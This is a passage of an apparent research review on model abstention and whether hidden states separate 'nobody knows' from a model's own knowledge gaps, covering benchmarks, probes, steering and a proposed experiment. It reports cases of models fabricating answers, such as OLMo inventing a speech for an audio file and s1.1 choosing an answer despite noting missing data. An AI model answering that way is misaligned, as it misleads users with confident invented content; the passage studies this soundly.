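*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention much more broadly, testing 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It left out SelfAware because that dataset mixes several reasons for having no answer without labelling them. The benchmark sorts questions into six scenarios. One of them, "Answer Unknown", covers questions that have no documented and generally agreed answer and would stay unanswerable however much detail the user added.

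That definition is close to collective ignorance, but the questions are more varied. The scenario includes the unsolved problems from Known-Unknown Questions and that set's questions about the future, such as who will host the Olympics in 2050. It also includes requests that a text-only model cannot carry out. In one example, a user asks for a translation of an Italian audio file, and OLMo 7B invents a speech about national security. A person could find out what the file says by listening to it, so this request does not involve collective ignorance.

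Leading models generally did well in only one scenario, Answer Unknown. Some were nearly perfect on one of its datasets, the known unknowns from an older benchmark called BIG-Bench. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 79% of the Answer Unknown questions, compared with 53% of the questions with false premises.

This fits the earlier argument that models can learn from their training text what nobody knows, whereas a false premise may be new to them. Assistant training may also help, because some developers train on similar questions. For example, the training data for Tülu 3, a family of open models, include questions from one of the benchmark's sources.

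The 79% for Llama is hard to reconcile with its 24% on SelfAware. The questions differ, and so do the definitions of abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it expresses doubt, adds caveats or presents several views, even if it also gives a partial answer. Their judge, another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human verdicts 88% of the time, but it was given the benchmark's label for whether the model should abstain, which could have made its verdicts more generous. The 55-point gap suggests that neither figure is a precise estimate of how often Llama acknowledges in its replies that an answer is unknown.

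### Reasoning training and newer models

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which might be expected to help a model notice that a question has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found the opposite. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they came from:

| Assistant | Abstention when appropriate | Reasoning version | Abstention when appropriate |
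|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | s1.1 32B | 43% |

The average fall was 24 percentage points. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers to solvable problems more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

In one example, the researchers removed the details from a maths problem about a sliding ladder, leaving only the question of how fast the ladder's top was moving at a certain height. s1.1 wrote several times in its reasoning that the ladder's length was missing. It then tried various lengths, failed to match any of the listed answers, and chose one anyway. More generally, expressions of doubt were more common in the reasoning than in the final answers.

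Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward makes models less likely to abstain. If a model is rewarded only for matching a known correct answer, it never earns a reward for saying that a question cannot be answered. Results for the Tülu 3 models fit this account. Earlier stages of assistant training mostly improved abstention, but the final stage, which rewarded checkable answers, reduced it. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models, much as the hint had helped Flan-UL2 in 2023.

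Studies of newer models found similar results on related tasks. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026) compared assistant and reasoning versions of models including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions abstained less well relative to their performance on answerable tasks, even though they detected early on that information was missing. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models images and instructions for a robot, including instructions the robot could not sensibly follow. GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher levels of reasoning.

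The most recent of these tests, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), used multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Eight models, including ChatGPT 5.6 and several versions of Claude and Gemini, could abstain instead of choosing an option. When the correct answer was listed, their abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. When the researchers replaced it with a wrong one, the rates rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant for just two models. As with Llama on SelfAware, abstention depended far more on the model's general tendency to abstain than on whether a correct answer was available.

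In all three studies, people have the missing information or could supply it. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published scores for this year's models on the Answer Unknown scenario, so it is unclear whether newer models still do well on it or whether more reasoning has made them worse.

### No known feature for "nobody knows"

No one appears to have published a feature or circuit specific to "this is unsolved" or "scientists do not know". The closest candidate is the Gemma 2B latent for missing information.

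That absence may be due more to the search than to the models. Sparse autoencoders are already available for several open models, and researchers could adapt the method Ferrando and colleagues used for names. They could look for latents that are active on a question about Euclid's birthday but not on one about Charles Darwin's, which is on record. Both people are famous, and the questions could be identical apart from the names. A latent that passed this test across many such pairs would also have to stay inactive on the question about the depth of the Finnish lake. Otherwise, it might only indicate that the model has no answer.

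## Direct tests of whether the two are separate

Like such a latent, a probe or direction for collective ignorance should not respond to the model's own gaps. Three results together would show that a model has separate signals for what nobody knows and for what it does not know itself:

1. A probe for questions that nobody can answer and a probe for the model's own gaps both do clearly better than a classifier that sees only the words.
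2. Each probe also works on new datasets of its own kind, but not on the other kind.
3. Removing one direction changes the model's replies about things nobody knows and leaves its replies about its own gaps alone, while removing another direction does the reverse.

Any one of these results can mislead without the others. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published all three for these two kinds of ignorance. Two studies from 2026 come closest, but they make different comparisons. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compares gaps in a model's own knowledge with several kinds of unanswerable questions. Kamiński and colleagues compare known-unknown questions with questions that lack necessary information, and they do not test gaps in the model's own knowledge.

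### Where own gaps should fall: a worked example

Wagner sorts questions into three groups. C questions have a known answer, and the model gives it. W questions also have a known answer, but the model gives a wrong one, so most of them reflect gaps in the model's own knowledge. U questions have no correct answer. If a researcher trains a probe only on C and U questions and then uses it to score W questions, the scores will depend on what the model's hidden states contain.

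In the simplest case, the hidden states contain a single scale of recall strength. Say that C questions average 3 on this scale, W questions 0.5 and U questions 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The probe has nothing else to learn. The position of the W questions between the other two groups is

position = (mean of W − mean of U) / (mean of C − mean of U)

which is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. The own gaps land close to the unanswerable questions.

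Now suppose the hidden states contain two independent quantities, recall and answerability, each again with a standard deviation of 1. The best weights for telling C from U are then the differences between the two groups on each quantity, 1.5 for recall and 3 for answerability.

| Group | Recall | Answerability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 × 1.5 + 3 × 3 = 11.25 |
| W | 0 | 3 | 1.5 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9 |
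| U | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The W questions score 9 / 11.25 = 0.8, close to the score of the questions the model answers correctly. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC with one scale is 0.64 between W and U and 0.96 between C and W. With two axes, it is 0.97 between W and U and 0.68 between C and W.

Even if the axes are fully independent, the W questions do not reach 1, because C and U questions also differ in recall and the probe uses that difference. If C and U differed by 3 on both axes, the W questions would fall exactly halfway. An intermediate position would therefore not be evidence against separate signals.

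A single scale could still put W near C if the model recalled its wrong answers as strongly as its right ones, but this should show in its confidence in those answers. A harder problem is that the answerability column could stand for anything that C and W questions share and U questions lack. If the C and W questions came from trivia quizzes and the U questions from philosophy forums, a column that tracked only whether a question sounds like a quiz would produce the same 0.8.

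### Own gaps against unanswerable questions

Wagner ran this test on five chat models. Most of them got 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware. Each model answered every question in a few words. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right, so there were more W questions than C questions.

Wagner saved the hidden state at the end of each prompt. To measure output confidence, Wagner also saved the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token. Wagner then trained logistic regressions to predict, from either the hidden state or the confidence measures, whether a question was answerable and whether the model had answered it correctly. The last three rows of the table come from the probe trained only on C and U questions.

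| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability from hidden states (AUROC) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Answerability from output confidence (AUROC) | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Correctness from hidden states (AUROC) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Correctness from output confidence (AUROC) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
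| Position of W (U = 0, C = 1) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| W against U (AUROC) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| C against W (AUROC) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

These figures are close to those for two axes in the worked example and far from those for a single scale. The gradual fall in the position of W is also consistent with two axes. Correctness is easier to decode in the larger models, so a probe trained on C and U gives recall more weight, which moves the W questions towards U.

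The models were also less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. In Gemma, on a scale where the overall average is about zero, confidence averaged 0.77 for C questions, −0.23 for W and −0.05 for U. The model was about equally unsure of questions it got wrong and questions that have no answer, yet the probe separated the two almost perfectly using its hidden states. On SelfAware, then, the probe detects more than the model's lack of an answer.

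The probe may, however, be detecting the wording of the questions. A classifier that counted the words in the same questions scored 0.87. SelfAware's answerable questions all come from the same few question-answering datasets, whether or not a particular model can answer them, so a probe that had learned their style would also group W with C. Leaving W questions out of the training shows that the labels did not force this grouping, but style could still have contributed to it. Wagner accepts that most of the signal in SelfAware can be found in the surface features of the questions, and that part of it can be recovered from some models by asking them whether they can answer, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.88.

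CREPE controls better for wording because all its questions come from one Reddit forum, where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them rest on a false premise. On a balanced sample of 1,000 questions, the words-only score fell to 0.59. Logistic probes on the hidden states scored 0.69 to 0.73 and difference-of-means directions 0.74 to 0.78, while output confidence scored only 0.50 to 0.58. Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE without refitting. The hidden states thus contain some information about bad questions that is hard to get from the wording alone. This signal is much weaker than the SelfAware scores suggest, but part of it seems to be common to both datasets.

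CREPE cannot settle the question about own gaps, though, because its false premises are not cases of collective ignorance and it has no C and W groups. Its answers are long explanations, which Wagner could not mark right or wrong by matching them to a list. The finding that own gaps group with answerable questions comes only from SelfAware, which has the serious wording problem.

The weaker signal is still useful. When Wagner told Llama to point out any false assumption, it objected to 74% of the questions with false premises and 57% of the sound ones, or 1.3 justified objections for each unjustified one. Wagner then gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most doubtful. Llama then objected to 42% of the questions with false premises and 14% of the sound ones, which raised the ratio to 3. Picking 35% of the questions at random left it at 1.3. The probe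 therefore recovers information that the model does not use when given the instruction alone.

Using two signals also made it easier to decide when a model should answer. Wagner limited how often the model could answer unanswerable questions and how often it could give wrong answers to the others. Within those limits, a single cut-off on output confidence let Llama give only 5 of its 16 correct answers in the final test. Separate cut-offs for confidence and answerability let it give 12. Merging both signals into one score let it give 13, so the gain came from having both kinds of information, not from keeping them separate.

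### The comparison missing from Wagner's results

Wagner ran a smaller set of experiments that control the wording much more tightly. Each item is about a country's capital, official language or currency, and its form stays fixed while the country changes. The "unknown" items name real but obscure countries, such as the Comoros, that a small model may not know about.

For Gemma 2 2B, a score built from sparse autoencoder latents separated these items from the known ones with AUROCs of 0.93 to 1.00. A probe on Qwen2.5 3B reached 0.80 for capitals and 0.87 for languages. Output confidence did no better than 0.55 in either model. On 30 sets of items about capitals, chosen so that the answer could not be predicted from population, the Gemma score still had an AUROC of 0.96.

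These are probably own gaps, but Wagner labelled countries by prominence, not by whether the model failed, and one of the examples, Nauru, has no official capital. Wagner uses the word "answerability" both here and for SelfAware, where own gaps counted as answerable, so the same question about the Comoros would belong with U in one experiment and with W in the other.

That makes it possible to run an informative test without new data, by applying the SelfAware probe to the obscure countries and the obscure-country probe to SelfAware's W and U questions. If the two signals are separate, the SelfAware probe should classify the Comoros as answerable, and the obscure-country probe should group W with U. Wagner reports neither result.

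### Known-unknown questions against missing information

Kamiński and colleagues worked with six chat models of 8 to 31 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. They used about 600 questions from each of six datasets, two for each reason that a question may have no answer:

- In SUM and UMWP, maths problems lack something needed to solve them.
- In SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, a passage lacks the fact that the question asks for.
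- SelfAware and Known-Unknown Questions supply the questions with no known answer. From the latter, the researchers kept the categories for unsolved, future, controversial and counterfactual matters.

SUM is especially useful because each unsolvable problem is a lightly edited copy of a solvable one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) lists five kinds of edit: deleting key information, making it ambiguous, adding unrealistic conditions, introducing unrelated objects, and deleting the question.

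At first, the results seem to show a clear separation. Probes transferred between the two maths datasets with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97, and between the two passage datasets with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90. Probes trained on SelfAware scored about 0.995 on new SelfAware questions but only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM, close to chance.

The SelfAware probe's failure on maths is weaker evidence for separate signals than it seems, because transfer in the opposite direction was much better in the same study. A probe trained on maths and passage questions together scored 0.86 on SelfAware in Gemma 4 12B and 0.68 in Ministral 3 8B, although these figures come from whichever layer worked best. If known-unknown questions had a wholly separate signal, this probe should have failed too. Perhaps the SelfAware probe fails on maths because style is enough to solve SelfAware, so the probe could do well in training without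 learning the signal that the datasets share.

The researchers also tried their probes on conversations in which a user reveals a problem piece by piece. These problems again had no answer because information was missing, but in three of four models the probes scored only 0.20 to 0.55 at the layers where they normally work. New probes trained on such conversations scored about 0.93. Probes can therefore fail to transfer to a new format even when the reason for having no answer stays the same.

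### How much the wording gives away

Kamiński and colleagues trained words-only classifiers on their datasets as well. The table combines some of their scores with Wagner's.

| Dataset | Why there is no answer | Words-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | Mixed, including unsettled science and taste | 0.87 (Wagner), 0.94 (Kamiński and colleagues) |
| Known-Unknown Questions | Unsolved, future, controversial or counterfactual | 0.94 |
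| CREPE | False premise | 0.59 |
| MuSiQue | The passage lacks a fact | 0.48 |
| SUM | The maths problem is flawed | 0.24 |

The score for SUM is below chance, probably because its questions come in pairs. When one question of a pair is in the training data, the classifier learns its label and gives the same label to the other, which is nearly identical but has the opposite label. A classifier of this kind fails completely on the matched datasets but does well on both known-unknown datasets.

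A words-only classifier trained on one known-unknown dataset scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other, so adding the second dataset does not solve the wording problem. Because a probe could transfer well between the two by detecting a shared style, good transfer would not be evidence of a shared signal for collective ignorance.

The researchers tried to correct for this by removing from the hidden states the part that word counts could predict. Before running each analysis, they fixed a rule for interpreting it, and they treated an AUROC above 0.65 as a sign that a probe had transferred. The last two columns of the table compare transfer after this correction from one known-unknown dataset to the other and from SelfAware to maths.

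| Model | SelfAware to SUM, uncorrected | SelfAware to SUM, corrected | Between known-unknown datasets, corrected | SelfAware to both maths datasets, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
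| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

After the correction, transfer to SUM improved in every model and exceeded 0.65 in three. A signal for known-unknown questions remained, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 within SelfAware. But in both Gemma models this signal transferred better to maths than to the other known-unknown dataset, and in three more models the two figures differed by only 0.02. Only Granite showed a clear gap in the direction expected if the signals were separate.

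A correction like this can also remove too much. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three types of reasoning, each represented by a single benchmark, and it reached 100% accuracy. After they removed everything that could be predicted from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

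They conclude that the probe had detected only the format of the tasks. But every problem of one type came from the same benchmark, so correcting for the benchmark also removed the differences between types. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three types of reasoning. When each label has its own source, a statistical correction cannot show which of the two the probe learned. SelfAware has nearly the same problem, because its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different places.

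### Layers and whitening

The apparent separation also depends on which layer is probed. For each model, Kamiński and colleagues used a single layer for all datasets, the one with the best average within-dataset score. The probe trained on Known-Unknown Questions failed to transfer to SUM in five of the six models when they chose the layer using all six datasets, but succeeded in three when they chose it using their original four.

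They then compared directions instead of scores. For each reason, they computed the direction as the difference of means between unanswerable and answerable questions. In all six models, the known-unknown direction was 5 to 16 degrees further from the maths and passage directions than those two were from each other.

Angles depend on how much each number in the hidden state normally varies. Suppose that the maths direction is (1, 0) and the known-unknown direction is (1, 2). The angle between them is 63 degrees. If the second number typically varies four times as much as the first, a difference of 2 in it is not very remarkable. Dividing each number by its typical spread turns the second direction into (1, 0.5), and the angle shrinks to 27 degrees. Whitening does this for the whole hidden state, and also removes correlations between its numbers:

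h → Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

After whitening, the extra angle ranged from −2.4 to +1.4 degrees. It was not reliably above zero in any model and was reliably below zero in three. Neither the angles before whitening nor those after it are the true ones, since later layers may respond to some small differences and not to some large ones. But the evidence for a real separation that affects the model's processing would be more convincing if the separation appeared both before and after whitening.

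Kamiński and colleagues call the separation unresolved, which seems right. They have good evidence that signals transfer between datasets where information is missing for the same reason, but this neither establishes nor rules out a separate signal for questions nobody can answer. They also planned to steer the models but did not, and they conclude that the field needs known-unknown questions matched in wording with answerable ones.

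### What steering shows so far

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used matched questions of this sort to find directions for steering Qwen3-4B. For one direction, they made clear questions ambiguous, for example by dropping the year from "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" For another, which they call "model knowledge", they replaced a real name with an invented one, so that a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* became one about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*. They computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others.

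Adding either direction made the model abstain more often on questions of the matching kind, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often. Random directions had no such effect. But each direction also changed how often the model abstained on the other kind of question, so the experiment does not show that the two kinds of abstention can be controlled independently, as separate signals would require.

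This happened even though the directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.16 between the most effective ones. The main experiments used a push of length 16, so even this small overlap moved the state by about 16 × 0.16 = 2.6 along the other direction, and small pushes had a noticeable effect in this model. Low cosines are therefore weak evidence that two signals work separately.

The "model knowledge" questions, like the question about the invented Belgian botanist, involve neither things the model itself doesn't know nor things nobody knows. The study does show that matched questions are useful, because directions from its matched pairs had larger effects than directions from separately collected datasets.

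Other steering results suggest that models' abstention is somewhat specialised to the reason a question is unanswerable. *Dr. No* (2026) steers models with sparse autoencoder latents and finds that this improves abstention more on some kinds of unanswerable question than on others. Latents found on SUM carried over well to other flawed maths problems, but MuSiQue was harder, perhaps because the missing fact becomes apparent only after several steps of reasoning.

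*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) builds directions from lists of words that express doubt or certainty, without relying on the wording of questions. It does this by tracing backwards how each hidden state affects the probability of those words. Its four categories are ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Incompleteness covers both missing information and missing knowledge, so the results cannot separate what nobody knows from what the model does not know. Someone could apply the same method to two new lists, one with words like "unsolved" and the other with words like "forgotten". The resulting directions would not depend on the style of SelfAware's questions, though they might reflect only how the model talks about ignorance.

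### A larger model as the judge of what is knowable

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model instead of labelled questions. If a small model is uncertain about the next token and a much larger one is confident, the small model probably has a gap in its knowledge. For example, a large model should confidently predict "Sweden" after "Vänern is the largest lake in", even if a small one does not. Both models should be uncertain after "Vänern is", because the sentence could continue in many ways.

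"Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" trains a linear probe on LLaMA 7B's hidden states to tell apart two groups of tokens. All the tokens come from text that the models had not trained on, and LLaMA 7B's prediction for each had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. A larger LLaMA model was almost certain about the tokens in one group and about as uncertain as the small model about those in the other. The groups were balanced, and the same preceding tokens were equally common in both, so the probe could not rely on the previous word.

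The probe scored 0.93 to 0.94 on Wikipedia articles and 0.79 to 0.88 on code, parliamentary proceedings and question-and-answer forums. The small model's own entropy scored 0.54. The task was easier than it would be in practice because it left out tokens that the large model predicted with moderate confidence. Including them lowered accuracy in one experiment from the high 80s to about 75%.

This is good evidence that a small model's hidden states distinguish "there is a definite answer here that I lack" from "this could go many ways", if the first-person wording is only shorthand for the two groups of tokens. But it is not evidence about collective ignorance, because the tokens on which both models were uncertain include both free choices of wording and facts that the large model had failed to learn. If neither model has learned the depth of the Finnish lake, that depth goes in the same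 group as the many ways to continue "Vänern is". Euclid's birthday might not enter the data at all, since both models could confidently predict "unknown".

Which tokens fall into each group also depends on the larger model used. A better model would predict with confidence some tokens that LLaMA 65B did not. Liang and colleagues similarly argue that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the setting.

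Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no second model at test time. They gave the small model a copy of the text with a possible next token added, followed by the original text again, and measured whether it repeated that token. They reasoned that a model should be more likely to repeat the token when it lacks a fact than when many continuations are possible. This method scored 0.68 to 0.71 with LLaMA 7B but only 0.53 to 0.54 with three Pythia models. The study's strong results came from probes trained on labels from the larger model, and the label-free method relied on outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore overstates the findings when it cites the study as showing that hidden states can separate the two kinds of uncertainty without labels.

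### A proposed experiment

Comparing two models could also solve the wording problem, though nobody appears to have run the test proposed here. It would use questions that people settled after one model's training cutoff and before another's, so that identically worded questions would be open at the first cutoff and settled by the second.

The shipwreck from earlier would be a suitable case. The older model was trained on statements that nobody knows why the ship sank, and the newer one was also trained on the divers' report. The Jacobian conjecture would also work for models trained before and after the counterexample. A full test would need four sets of questions on the same subjects and in the same form.

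| Set | Status for the older model | Status for the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Still open | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |
| Settled between the cutoffs | Nobody knows | Someone knows |
| Settled long ago but obscure | Own gap | Own gap |
| Settled long ago and famous | The model knows | The model knows |

The experiment would proceed as follows:

1. Ask both models every question several times and in several phrasings. Keep an obscure question only if both fail, and a famous one only if both succeed.
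2. Check by hand whether each question is really open or settled. This is worth the effort, since Lavi and colleagues traced 26 of 100 apparent errors by their method to wrong labels in the benchmarks.
3. In each model, train a "nobody knows" probe to tell open questions from obscure ones. The model lacks the answer to both, so a signal that meant only "no answer available" could not separate them.
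4. Apply this probe to the questions settled between the cutoffs, and compare their position with that of the open and obscure questions in the same model.

If the probe relies on wording, the recently settled questions should score about the same in both models, because their wording has not changed. If the probe detects what the model has learned about human knowledge, these questions should score like open questions in the older model and like settled ones in the newer model.

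The most informative cases would be those in which the newer model has learned that a question has been answered but not what the answer is. For example, its training text might include reports that divers had found the cause of the sinking, but none that named the cause. People would then know the answer, but the model still could not give it. A separate signal for collective ignorance should therefore be weaker than in the older model, while a single signal for all missing answers should be unchanged.

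People write more about open problems than about obscure settled ones, so the researcher would have to take particular care to match the sets on how often their subjects appear in ordinary text. The sets would also have to be fairly large. With 50 questions in each of two groups, a probe that detects nothing would still score between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples. With 150 in each, the range narrows to 0.43 to 0.57. Finding 150 recently settled questions of the same form may be the hardest part.

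Two released models also differ in more than their training cutoffs. A useful check would be to continue training two copies of one open base model, one on reports that a set of questions had been settled and the other on similar reports that did not mention this. The copies would differ in little else, although short training on selected documents may not change a model in the same way as ordinary pretraining.

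The last step is to steer the newer model. The researcher would derive one direction from open and obscure questions and another from obscure and famous ones, then remove each in turn and test the model on subjects not used to find them. Random directions and a direction for fame would serve as controls. The researcher would have to count "nobody knows" and "I don't know" as different replies, since both are abstentions and a change from one to the other would otherwise go unnoticed.

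If the first removal affected only replies about open questions and the second affected only replies about obscure ones, that would be strong evidence for separate signals. If the probes passed every test but each removal affected replies to both kinds of question equally, the hidden states would encode the difference between the two kinds of ignorance, but the model's decision to abstain would not depend on it.

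## Whether models can say which kind of ignorance they have

Chatbot users can't see a model's hidden states, so they depend on the reason it gives for not answering. Most tests of abstention ignore that reason. Yin and colleagues detect uncertainty on SelfAware by comparing each reply with 16 reference sentences, including "It is not known", "We do not know" and "I'm not sure", and they count a close match with any of them equally. The judging prompt in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) treats "the answer is unknown" and "out of scope of its knowledge" as the same correct abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) scores whether models abstain when they lack knowledge, whatever reason they give.

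The wording of a hedge affects readers. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, cite an experiment by Kim and others with 404 people. When a system hedged with "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and did their task more accurately. "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

### How UA-Bench scores a stated reason

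Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, built the largest test that does score the reason. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has 3,505 questions, and they ran it on 18 models, counting the thinking (reasoning) and non-thinking versions of a model separately. Each model had to end its reply with one of three outputs:

- an answer, if it was very confident;
- "Model Uncertain", if the question has a single correct answer in principle but the model was not confident of producing it without tools;
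- "Data Uncertain", if the question is too ambiguous or incomplete to have a single correct answer.

| | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 165 questions from GAIA and 1,000 from MuSiQue, which normally require web search or supporting passages | 1,032 from SelfAware |
| Maths | 674 olympiad problems | 634 easier problems with a premise removed |

The models had no search tool or passages, so they failed most of the answerable knowledge questions. If a model failed an answerable question, for whatever reason, the correct label was "Model Uncertain". The correct label therefore depended on the model as well as the question.

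Ren and colleagues calculate one F1 score for each label. Let r be the share of questions that deserve the label and get it, and f the share of questions in the other group that get it wrongly. Precision is then r / (r + f), recall is r, and the F1 score simplifies to

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

Suppose a model gives the following outputs.

| Output | 1,000 unanswerable questions | 500 answerable questions it failed |
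|---|---|---|
| "Data Uncertain" | 800 (80%) | 200 (40%) |
| "Model Uncertain" | 100 (10%) | 150 (30%) |
| An answer | 100 (10%) | 150 (30%) |

Its score for recognising unanswerable questions is 2 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8 + 0.4) = 0.73, or 73 on a 100-point scale. Its score for recognising its own limits is 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.43, or 43.

Under this formula, a program that always output "Data Uncertain" would score 67 for unanswerable questions and 0 for its own limits, while one that chose between the two labels by coin toss would score 50 on both. Abstaining on questions the model could have answered would lower its accuracy but neither of these scores, because those questions count as failures once the model abstains.

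### What the models answered

The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Knowledge: unanswerable | Knowledge: own limits | Maths: unanswerable | Maths: own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 mini (thinking) | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
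| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 60.8 | 35.6 | 47.4 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

All 18 models scored lower at recognising their own limits than at recognising unanswerable questions when tested on knowledge, and 12 did when tested on maths. Ren and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise a flawed question but have trouble telling it apart from one that is merely too hard for them.

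Gemini's score of 72.0 on unanswerable questions is only about five points above what a constant reply of "Data Uncertain" would earn, and no model exceeded 78.2 on the knowledge questions. Gemini's own-limit score of 29.0 is clearly poor. The scoring formula implies that it gave "Model Uncertain" for only 17% to 24% of the answerable questions it failed. It could have labelled anywhere from none to 78% of its failures "Data Uncertain", with wrong answers making up the remainder. A model that invents answers can therefore get the same own-limit score as one that wrongly faults the question.

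Ren and colleagues give examples of models mistaking their own ignorance for a problem with the question, and the reverse. One question asks which joke an editor removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The page's edit history would show the answer, but models called the question "vague" or "unverifiable". A maths problem about two chocolate makers doesn't give either one's output, but models attributed the difficulty to their own inability to solve it.

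### Thinking and the missing label

Qwen3-235B scored 84.8 for identifying its own limits in maths, but its thinking version scored 0.0. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning leads a model to treat every problem as solvable, and so to attribute its failures to missing or ambiguous information. This would fit Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that models abstain less after reasoning training.

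Despite its zero on maths, the thinking model did use the "Model Uncertain" label on knowledge questions. Its score of 40.5 there was possible only if it gave the label correctly for at least a quarter of its failures. On maths, it failed about 135 of the 674 olympiad problems and gave the label for none of those failures. The non-thinking version failed about 142 and gave the label for at least 74% of them. Something about difficult maths stopped the thinking model from using the label.

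The published scores don't show whether the model faulted the problems instead. Given those scores, "Data Uncertain" could account for anywhere from none to 94% of the 135 failures. The rest would be wrong answers, which would support the idea that the model expects a solution but not the idea that it then finds fault with the question.

Some of those "wrong answers" may be replies that were cut off at the length limit. If the scoring program finds no boxed final output, it takes the end of the text and counts it as an attempted answer unless it contains a label. A thinking model that was cut off would therefore get no credit for recognising its limits. Thinking raised maths accuracy in four of the five Qwen3 pairs but lowered it from 72.3% to 35.5% in the 4-billion-parameter pair, which suggests that at least one model was affected. Ren and colleagues checked 100 outputs from three models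 by hand and found no mistakes in the labels, but a check that small could miss a problem confined to a few other models.

Unfinished replies would also be concentrated among questions that a model cannot answer. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* reports rerunning 6,000 Gemma 4 12B replies that had exceeded a 3,000-token limit, with the limit raised to 8,000. About half still did not finish, 45.2% showed that the model did not know the fact, and only 1.3% showed that it did.

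Thinking does not always have this effect. GPT-5 mini, a thinking model, had the highest own-limit score in maths, 89.5. Thinking lowered the own-limit score on maths in all five Qwen3 pairs, but raised it on knowledge questions in three of them. How a developer trains a model to reason and the kind of question therefore seem to matter more than whether the model thinks.

The fixed reply format is another possible cause. Ren and colleagues partly tested this on GAIA with Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 mini. When the prompt offered only "I don't know", the models abstained about as often as they did with the two labels combined. This comparison cannot show whether a model forced to pick a label picks the reason it would have given in its own words. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an explicit "uncertain" option stopped models from making unfounded assumptions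 in some settings but not in others, so a better format probably would not remove every error.

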